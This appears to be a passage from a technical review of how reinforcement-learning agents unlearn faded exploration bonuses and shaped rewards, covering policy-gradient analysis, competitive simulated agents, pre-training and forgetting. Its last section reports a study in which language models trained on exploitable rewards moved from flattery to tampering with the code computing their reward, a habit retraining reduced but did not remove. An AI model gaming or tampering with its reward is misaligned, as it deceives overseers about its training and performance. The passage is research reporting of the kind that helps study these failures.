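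Hennes and colleagues show that this method is the same as Hedge, an algorithm that chooses according to the sum of past rewards, when there is a single state and rewards are exact. They describe it as quick to adapt, based on a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Hedge's regret stayed constant however long the game lasted. But they measured regret against the best single action for the whole game, which is tails. An agent that sums its rewards keeps playing heads until 80% of the rounds have passed, yet it scores the same as an agent that plays tails throughout.

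Averaging has the same weakness. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) points out that if the rewards change after T steps, the bias in a long-run average falls to 1/(n + 1) of its original size after nT more steps. To remove 90% of the bias, the agent has to train for nine times as long as it did before the change.

### Old bonuses in value estimates

A learner that keeps a table of values can unlearn a bonus much faster. With a step size of 0.1, each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the latest result, so 22 visits remove about 90% of an old bonus (0.9²² ≈ 0.098).

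The loop takes longer because the value of a lap includes 0.9 times the old estimate of the next lap. Each visit therefore removes only 1% of the error, and losing 90% of the old bonus takes 230 visits. Still, under a linear fade, a Q-learning agent that already knows the goal's value switches to the goal about 100 laps after the halfway mark, regardless of the run's length. In a run of 10,000 updates, it switches at about update 5,100, compared with 10,000 for the policy gradient.

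The value estimate for a state changes only when the agent visits that state. If the estimate for a remote room still includes a bonus from early training, it stays too high until the agent returns. An estimate that is too high encourages the visits that correct it, unlike one that is too low, such as the estimate for a goal the agent has never tried.

*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) identifies a general problem with adding an exploration bonus to the reward. The bonus for reaching a new place stays in the value estimate after the place has stopped being new, so agents explore too much and can get stuck moving between neighbouring states. Lowering the bonus weight reduces future bonuses but does not remove those already in the estimates.

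One study compared two Q-learning agents with a step size of 0.1. The first added the bonus to the task reward, while the second kept separate values for the two, as OIM does. The bonus was 0 for trying an action in a state for the first time and −1 for each repeat. In a grid world where a taxi must collect and deliver a passenger, exploration stopped once the agent had passed five test episodes in a row.

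| Agent | Episodes until exploration stopped | Average return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus added to the reward | 242 | −33.26 |
| Separate values | 111 | 0.08 |

The returns varied widely between runs, with a spread of 67 for the agent with the added bonus. In a cliff-walking task, Morere and Ramos stopped both exploration and learning after 30 episodes. The return of the agent with the added bonus then fell sharply, while the other agent kept performing well. This result therefore shows how much of the bonus was in the estimates at that point, but not how long the agent would have taken to unlearn it.

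Many deep reinforcement learning agents learn both a value estimate and a policy, and the policy adjusts only after the values have changed. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Q-learning for its exploring agent because a separately trained policy would adapt more slowly to a changing bonus.

### When the agent learns from samples

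The formula assumes that every update uses the correct value of both actions, but a real agent learns about the goal only when it goes there. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that the usual sampled update equals the exact gradient on average. When the policy almost always chooses the wrong action, however, that average consists of many updates that barely change the policy and a few large ones.

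In the run of 1,000 updates, the exact policy chooses the goal 0.2% of the time at the halfway mark. If a sampling agent has the same policy at that point and makes one choice per update, its policy hardly changes until it tries the goal, and it has about a 36% chance of never doing so in the remaining 500 updates. A longer run doesn't help. In a run of N updates, the chance of choosing the goal at the halfway mark is about 2/N and N/2 updates remain, so the agent can expect about one try whatever N is. Sampling many episodes per update does help, because their average is closer to the exact gradient.

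According to *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), an agent with a table of preferences eventually finds the best action at any constant learning rate. But in a finite run, the rate matters a great deal. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a slot machine problem with one best arm, one arm that is worse by a small amount Δ, and many arms that are worse by 1. The agent soon abandons the bad arms, but by then its preferences for the two good ones have drifted apart, and it may strongly prefer the slightly worse one. Unless the learning rate is about as small as Δ², the expected regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

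A small learning rate also weakens the guarantee on regret. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proves that when the learning rate η is small enough compared with the gaps between the arms, the regret over n rounds with k arms is at most of order k log(n) log(k)/η. A learning rate ten times smaller therefore makes this bound ten times larger.

### Why a third action slows recovery

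Even with exact gradients, the equality between learning time and unlearning time depends on having only two actions. Suppose β stays at 1 for n updates and then drops to zero. With two actions, the policy needs another n updates to return to even odds. A third action with zero reward changes this. While the loop has a reward of 2, the third action lowers the policy's average reward, which increases the loop's advantage and raises its preference faster. Once the bonus is gone, the loop and the third action both have zero reward, so the third action doesn't speed up unlearning in the same way. For large n, the update equation gives about 1.5n further updates instead of n.

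The same factor explains a result in the coin-matching game. When Hennes and colleagues added an action that always loses, the regret of the ordinary policy gradient grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. The agent spends the first 40% of the rounds learning to play heads, so unlearning it takes roughly the remaining 60%.

The delay can be much longer when the agent starts close to a wrong choice. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) tested a policy on three arms with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting at probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy moved towards a suboptimal arm and took more than 7,000 exact updates to escape. In an earlier experiment, Mei and colleagues found a starting point from which escape took about 8 million updates.

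Mei and Osband's remedy is to reduce the weight of updates for actions that are worse than average, especially rare ones. In the limit where those updates disappear, they prove a bound on the escape time that is proportional to the logarithm of the starting odds against the best arm. The bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − q), where q is the probability of the wrong arm, so it still grows quickly as the policy becomes more certain of that arm. The method works by removing the influence of bad third actions. The goal-and-loop problem has none, and a calculation for that problem shows that the modified update is no faster than the ordinary one.

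### Exponential time in a chain of decisions

In a problem with many states, slow unlearning in one state can delay the next. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved how bad this can get. Their agent has exact gradients, starts with all actions equally likely, and can start an episode in any state, so it has no difficulty exploring. For discount factors close to 1 and a small enough learning rate η, they construct problems with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates needed to get close to the best policy is at least of the order of

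(1/η) × S^(2^(c/(1 − γ))),

where S is the number of states and c is a positive constant. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

The construction is a chain of states in which the best action pays off only after the agent has learned to act well in states earlier in the chain. Until then, that action looks worse than the alternatives, so the updates keep lowering its probability. By the time it becomes the best choice, the agent almost never takes it, and its probability recovers slowly. Meanwhile, the updates lower the probability of the best action in the next state for even longer. Li and colleagues show that, ignoring constants, the waiting time at each stage is the previous stage's raised to the power of 1.5. A stage that takes 1,000 updates is followed by one that takes about 32,000, and then by one that takes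 5.6 million.

In this theorem, the best action changes because the agent's own later behaviour improves, not because of a bonus. A fading bonus has the same effect in a single state, since it makes an action look bad for a long time before it becomes the best one. But Li and colleagues built their chain to be as bad as possible, so the theorem does not imply that ordinary problems behave this way.

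Natural policy gradient avoids the blow-up. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a convergence result for it that does not depend on the number of states. Another option is to train the last decision first and hold it fixed while training the one before it, so that the best action in each state does not change during training. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) analyzes this approach for softmax policy gradient in problems with a fixed number of steps.

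### Remedies

Given the formula, one way to speed up unlearning is to limit how far the policy can move towards the loop. Hennes and colleagues stop changing the preferences once the gap between them exceeds a limit, mainly to avoid numerical problems. If the limit keeps the goal's probability at 1% or more, the agent has to make up an accumulated gap of only 54, however long the bonus lasted. Combining an entropy bonus with natural policy gradient has a similar effect, since updates older than about 1/τ then have little effect on the policy. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this combination to keep agents in a changing environment from settling too early.

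The table shows when the policy returns to even odds if β falls linearly to zero over N updates. β starts at 1 in every row except the second.

| Method | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no remedy | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Policy gradient, β starting at 0.75 | 667 | 6,667 |
| Policy gradient, probability at least 1% | 733 | 5,735 |
| Natural gradient, probability at least 1% | 568 | 5,214 |
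| Natural gradient, entropy weight of 0.1 | 510 | 5,010 |

Without a floor, the delay after the halfway mark grows in proportion to the length of the run. With a floor of 1%, it grows with the square root of the length, and with the entropy bonus it stays at about 10 updates. The floor makes the final policy choose the loop 1% of the time unless the designer removes it before the end. With the entropy bonus, the final policy chooses the loop only about 0.006% of the time here, but it would choose the worse action more often in a problem where the two actions are closer in value.

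*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyses another kind of floor, a log barrier, which penalises the policy as the probability of any action approaches zero. Unlike the ordinary gradient, the barrier's push on a rare action does not shrink with the action's probability. In the goal-and-loop problem, a barrier weight of 0.02 keeps the goal's probability at about 1% while β is 1.

A smaller starting weight also shortens the delay, because it reduces the total bonus the agent has to make up for. If the weight starts below 0.5, the loop is never the better choice, so the agent has nothing to unlearn. However, the designer rarely knows this threshold.

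Szita and Lőrincz, Behboudian and colleagues, and Morere and Ramos all used separate value functions, which keep the bonus out of the task estimates. A separate task policy, as in Schäfer and colleagues' decoupled method, also keeps the bonus out of the policy's updates. Its gap is 1 from the first update, so with exact gradients it would choose the goal 99% of the time after 54 updates, however β changed. With samples, it still depends on the explorer's visits to the goal, so the explorer may need a minimum level of randomness too.

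## What agents keep doing after the reward is withdrawn

The unlearning times in the goal-and-loop problem come from exact calculations with a single state. Results from experiments with neural networks are more mixed. When an added reward goes away, an agent may keep a skill that it learned for that reward, such as balancing, which is what the designer wants. It may also lose a useful skill or keep a harmful habit, such as circling. Early training can also damage the network, so that it learns worse from then on than a new network would. Few researchers have faded a bonus and then watched the agent for long, so the evidence for some of these effects comes only from experiments in which something else changed during training.

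### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated four-legged "ants" and humanoids with 17 powered joints to play physical games against each other. In sumo, an agent tries to knock its opponent down or push it out of a ring. In a penalty shoot-out, one agent kicks a ball at a goal and the other defends it. Two other games involved running past an opponent to a goal. The winner of a match generally got a reward of 1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both agents got −1,000 for a draw in sumo.

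An agent that cannot yet stand will almost never win by accident, so the researchers added a dense reward, meaning one that arrives at every step. A humanoid wrestler got 5 for each step it spent upright and lost 5 for each step it did not, with further deductions for effort, hard impacts and distance from the centre of the ring. The combined reward at step t was

rₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)R,

where sₜ is the dense reward and R is the match result, which counts only at the last step. The weight α fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 training iterations, or 1,000 in the shoot-out. This corresponds to a bonus weight β of α/(1 − α), which is 9 a tenth of the way through the fade, 1 at the halfway point and 0.11 when a tenth of the fade remains.

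Each iteration used 409,600 steps of experience, so the shorter fade lasted about 205 million steps. This was 10% to 15% of a typical run. The agents learned from match results alone for the rest of it, so they had far more time to unlearn the dense reward than they had spent learning from it.

The agents went on to block, duck, charge and feint, although none of these had directly earned dense reward. They also kept the ability to stand, but a wrestler that falls loses, so standing continued to help them earn the task reward after the dense reward had gone. To see whether the skill carried over, the researchers exposed a sumo agent to wind with no opponent present. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent that had trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95.

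To test whether the fade mattered, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that received the full dense reward plus the match result for the whole run. At intervals during training, these agents played 800 games against agents whose dense reward had faded, and lost by a clear margin in both sumo and the shoot-out. With the constant dense reward, the wrestlers had learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, the goalkeepers stood without defending, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

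A permanent standing reward makes a wrestler passive because ending the match early also ends the reward. Suppose a humanoid match lasts up to 500 steps, ignoring the deductions. The discount factor was 0.995. A wrestler can attack at step 250, which immediately wins or loses the match, or wait for a draw, since its opponent never attacks. If the match result is the only reward, attacking is better than waiting when it succeeds more than 36% of the time. Adding 5 per step for standing raises that threshold to 71%.

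This is direct evidence that a useful skill can outlast a faded reward when the task still needs the skill. It is weaker evidence about harmful habits. The right comparison would be an agent that never received the dense reward, but Bansal and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that such agents could not learn the games. They also tested only one fade length per game. *CompetEvo* (2024) uses the same linear formula to train fighting agents whose bodies change along with their policies, and after a set generation the reward depends only on the match result.

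Forbes and colleagues saw the opposite in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent's score fell as its exploration bonus approached zero, and the score never recovered. A likely reason is that the wrestling task gives rewards more regularly. A wrestler that can stand gets a result at the end of every match, so the task reward can take over as the dense reward fades. Points in Montezuma's Revenge are rare, so once the bonus is gone, the agent gets little reward for the steps between them.

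Agents can learn some small grid worlds without a bonus, so these worlds allow the missing comparison between agents trained with and without one. In the DoorKey world, the agents that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained with a count bonus mostly approached the key from the left, which took one more move than necessary. The bonus weight never fell, so it is unclear whether the agents would have stopped taking this detour if it had. To test this, the researchers could set the weight to zero, continue training, and keep comparing the agent's position on the grid with that of an agent that never had a bonus.

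### Training on a bonus first and a task later

In unsupervised pre-training, researchers withdraw the bonus all at once and hope that the behaviour persists. The agent first trains on an intrinsic reward alone, usually for a long time. The researchers then replace it with a task reward and continue training the same network, a stage called fine-tuning.

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark for this in *URLB*, with four tasks for each of three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm). They compared eight intrinsic rewards, including RND and ICM. Each agent trained for 2 million steps on its intrinsic reward and then for 100,000 steps on a task, with ten random seeds. A score of 100% means that the agent did as well as an ordinary agent trained on the task for 2 million steps.

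The best methods scored 40% to 70%. The researchers also fine-tuned agents that started from a random network, as a control. These agents did about as well as most of the pre-trained agents when given exact positions and speeds, but worse when given camera images. The benefit that survived the change of reward may therefore have been mainly an ability to interpret images rather than a way of behaving.

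Laskin and colleagues saved each agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million pre-training steps and fine-tuned every saved version. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pre-training left performance unchanged or made it worse. They consider this perhaps the biggest drawback of these methods.

One explanation is that an agent can explore widely during training and still end up with a narrow policy. Suppose it explores ten rooms in turn, leaving each when its bonus has worn off. Its stored experience covers all ten rooms, but its final policy may lead only to the last one. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) reports this pattern in a small maze-like world and links it to bonuses that keep changing as the agent explores. According to the paper, researchers can in principle reuse the stored experience if they can work out the task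 reward for it. *URLB* instead deletes the stored experience before fine-tuning, so only the networks carry over.

The value network also carries over, and its estimates still include bonuses that the agent will no longer receive. Laskin and colleagues did not test how much this contributed to the problem, but they suggest that better fine-tuning methods might solve part of it.

A bonus that works well when an agent trains on it from scratch may be a poor source of lasting behaviour. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) tested this in a grid world with six rooms in a row. An agent trained there from the start with a count bonus solved the task. But a policy trained with the count bonus in other worlds failed in this one, while a policy trained with C-BET, an intrinsic reward designed for such transfers, succeeded.

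### A frozen copy of the exploring policy

Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, studied the same change of reward on a much larger scale, in 57 Atari games. They pre-trained agents for up to 16 billion frames on the *Never Give Up* bonus, which they chose partly because it does not vanish. Many other bonuses reward variety over all of training, so the final policy may not explore.

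Researchers then continued training the pre-trained agents on the game's own score for up to 5 billion frames. These agents learned faster at first than new agents, but they soon stopped exploring as they had during pre-training. This is direct evidence that agents can lose a useful skill when an exploration bonus is removed abruptly.

Their remedy, behaviour transfer, keeps a copy of the exploring policy and never changes it, so it cannot forget anything. A second network learns the game and uses the copy in two ways:

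- At random moments, the copy takes control for a random number of steps. By the formula for these lengths, 61% of the takeovers last a single step, and about 0.6% last 100 steps or more.
- The agent also has one extra action, which is to do whatever the copy would do. It learns the value of this action like any other.

On 12 games, agents with a frozen copy reached a median score of 368, where 100 is the human level. Agents that had no pre-training and explored by random actions reached 196. Without either of the two uses, the median was 224. The comparison counts only frames in which the agent received the game's score, so it leaves out billions of frames of pre-training.

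The agent's use of the extra action peaked early and then slowly declined. Campos and colleagues suggest that the agent found more direct routes to points than the copy, which makes many exploratory moves along the way. The influence of the old behaviour faded without a schedule, at a pace that depended on how quickly the agent learned the game. With PIES, which fades advice over a set number of episodes, a designer has to choose the pace.

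The researchers also changed the rules of two games to test what happens when the old behaviour does not suit the task. In one version of Ms Pacman, the agent could score only by eating vulnerable ghosts and lost 10 points for each dot it ate. Agents starting from the pre-trained network often learned faster in the changed games but ended with lower scores. Across the Atari games, copying every layer except the output layers worked better than copying the whole network, perhaps because the full copy begins with habits that the task does not reward.

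These lower final scores are the closest evidence that an exploration bonus can have a harmful effect that lasts after its removal, since the agents had up to 5 billion frames to correct it. They do not show whether the cause was an old habit or a network that had become worse at learning. The frozen copy did not cause the same problem, and it raised scores even in the changed games where the copy alone earned very little or lost points.

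*Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) proposes giving the agent its own past experience as a reference during fine-tuning, so that it keeps exploratory behaviour that may help with the new task.

### How new learning erases old skills

Because neural networks share parameters between states, an agent can lose a skill in some states while learning in others. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested how much damage this does in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*.

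In one experiment, a robot arm had to complete four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object into place, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The agent had already learned the last two jobs, but it forgot them while learning the first two, which it had to complete before it could reach the others. Fine-tuned agents did no better than agents trained from scratch.

The researchers then penalized the agent for moving away from the old policy, measured by the KL divergence in stored states from the jobs it already knew. With this penalty, the agent completed all four jobs 80% of the time. If the jobs were equally hard and independent, this would mean a success rate of about 95% on each.

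The same pattern appeared in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent first trained on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then played from the beginning with an RND bonus. Agents with and without the penalty did about equally well until around 20 million steps, when they began to enter Room 7. From then on, the agents with the penalty did better.

The right penalty depended on what the old policy was good at. In NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, the old policy had learned to imitate a strong program from 115 billion recorded moves. It scored about 5,000 points, which fell during fine-tuning without a penalty. When the researchers penalised differences from the old policy in the states the agent was currently visiting, the score rose above 10,000. The same penalty failed completely in the other two tasks, because it also kept the agent close to the old policy in the early rooms and jobs, which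 that policy had never learned.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning in Large-Scale Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar finding by Baker and colleagues (2022), who pre-trained a policy on video. When they removed a KL penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point, training improved at first and then collapsed. The paper also reports that training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network can reduce forgetting in robot models.

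The agents had learned these skills from imitation or from part of the task, not from an exploration bonus. But the cause of the forgetting does not depend on how the agent learned the skill, so an agent could also lose a useful skill it learned under an early bonus if it does not use it for a while. A penalty that protects old behaviour holds the policy near its starting point if its weight is fixed. It can therefore bias the result, as any other added term can, and the designer may have to fade it too.

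### Lasting damage from early training

An agent that has dropped its old behaviour may still have a network that early training shaped badly. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used an image classifier because an agent's changing behaviour would have made the cause harder to isolate. The network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes over 2,500 passes through the data. The researchers altered the training data in one of three ways, gradually removed the alteration over the first 1,000 passes, and used the full, correct data for the remaining 1,500.

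| Change during the first 1,000 passes | Final error on training images | Final error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Some labels random, redrawn on every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Some labels wrong, corrected over time | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few images at first, more added over time | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fit the training images almost perfectly, but the three that started on altered data made more mistakes on new images, even after a long period of correct training. Igl and colleagues suggest that these networks reused "legacy features", such as sensitivity to certain patterns, that they had learned early and that were good enough to fit the later data.

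Researchers trained networks for 700 passes on data with a fixed share of errors or missing images, then for 800 passes on the correct data. They measured how useful the early features were by keeping them and training only a new last layer on the correct data. When this gave about 30% accuracy, the early training did little lasting harm. When it gave about 60%, the final network was markedly worse on new images. The results differed because the network replaced nearly useless features but kept using half-useful ones.

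A fading bonus may have a similar effect. A value network trained with one starts with targets that are too high and receives more accurate ones as the bonus's weight falls, much like the labels that the researchers corrected over time. They included wrong labels because an agent's value estimates can also be consistently wrong early in training. If the comparison holds, a bonus that partly agrees with the task would leave the worst lasting effects. The damage would appear in unfamiliar situations, so a designer who checks only the training score would miss it. This is a conjecture, since the experiment involved no bonus.

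The networks had learned the right answers for the training images, so a new network could learn those answers without the old features. When Igl and colleagues trained a new network to copy a damaged one's answers on the training images, it made no more mistakes on new images than a network trained on correct data throughout. Their method for agents, ITER, applies this by regularly replacing the agent's network with a new one. The new network learns to copy the old one while also learning to do well at the task, and the weight on copying falls linearly to zero in each round. In Climber, a game with randomly generated levels, agents with ITER scored higher on new levels but not on the levels they had trained on.

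Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a more severe effect, in which the agent can no longer learn from good data. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. After it had collected 100 steps of experience, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, then trained it normally. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

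In another test, the researchers updated an agent nine times per step, which made it learn badly. They then gave all the experience it had collected to a new agent with the same settings, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The experience was therefore enough to learn the task, but the first agent's networks had fitted the early data too closely.

Their remedy is to reset the last layers of the network, or all of it, at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. Performance drops after each reset but often recovers within a few thousand steps. Resets raised average scores by 26% for one method in 26 Atari games, and by 31% and 34% for two methods in simulated control tasks. These averages use only the middle half of the runs, and the researchers picked the best settings for each method with and without resets.

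An exploration bonus is also usually largest early in training. A designer could therefore reset the network when β reaches zero and let it learn again from stored experience using only the task reward. This would require storing the two rewards separately, and it would help only an agent that can learn from old data. Nikishin and colleagues used resets for a different purpose, but they found that regularly emptying the store of experience badly hurt performance, so a designer should keep the stored experience.

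### Retraining language models

The question of harmful habits arises most directly with language models, because some learn to earn a reward without doing what the designer wanted. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, beginning with flattery and ending with more blatant cheating. The models then occasionally tampered with the code that computed their reward, although they had not trained on that task. When the researchers retrained a model not to cheat on the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop.

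This experiment corrected a faulty reward rather than fading a bonus. A corrected reward can make the habit worse than the alternatives, whereas fading a bonus only removes the extra reward. The result shows that a harmful habit can survive retraining, but not how often a faded bonus leaves one behind.

Rare habits are hard to remove by reinforcement learning because a model learns only from the answers it produces. If it answers each question five times and cheats in 1% of its answers, about 5% of the groups of five contain a cheating answer to penalize. If it cheats in 0.1% of its answers, only about 0.5% of the groups do. As training succeeds, the habit becomes rarer, so each further reduction takes longer. The same slowdown occurs in the goal-and-loop problem when the policy rarely chooses one of the actions.

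Reinforcement learning also tends to leave much of a model's earlier behaviour in place. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used the same prompts for both methods and tried dozens of settings for each. Scores on tests of the models' earlier abilities fell less with reinforcement learning, and the KL divergence between a model before and after training predicted how much it forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, measured by the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training.

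Both papers measured abilities that the researchers wanted to keep. If the same is true of bad habits, reinforcement learning with a better reward may leave many of them unchanged unless the training questions bring them out. Neither paper tested this, and the abilities came from earlier training without an exploration bonus.

When a habit doesn't affect the task reward, fading the bonus may not weaken it at all. The vision models received a constant bonus of 0.1 for right answers that used a zoom tool. If the designer removes that bonus, and a model answers some question equally well with or without the tool, both kinds of right answer earn 1. As long as the model also gives some wrong answers, both kinds beat the average reward, and the exact policy gradient raises the preference for the more common kind faster. A model that learned to use the tool most of the time could therefore use it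 even more often after the bonus has gone. To stop the unnecessary calls, the designer has to add a small penalty for each call to the task reward.
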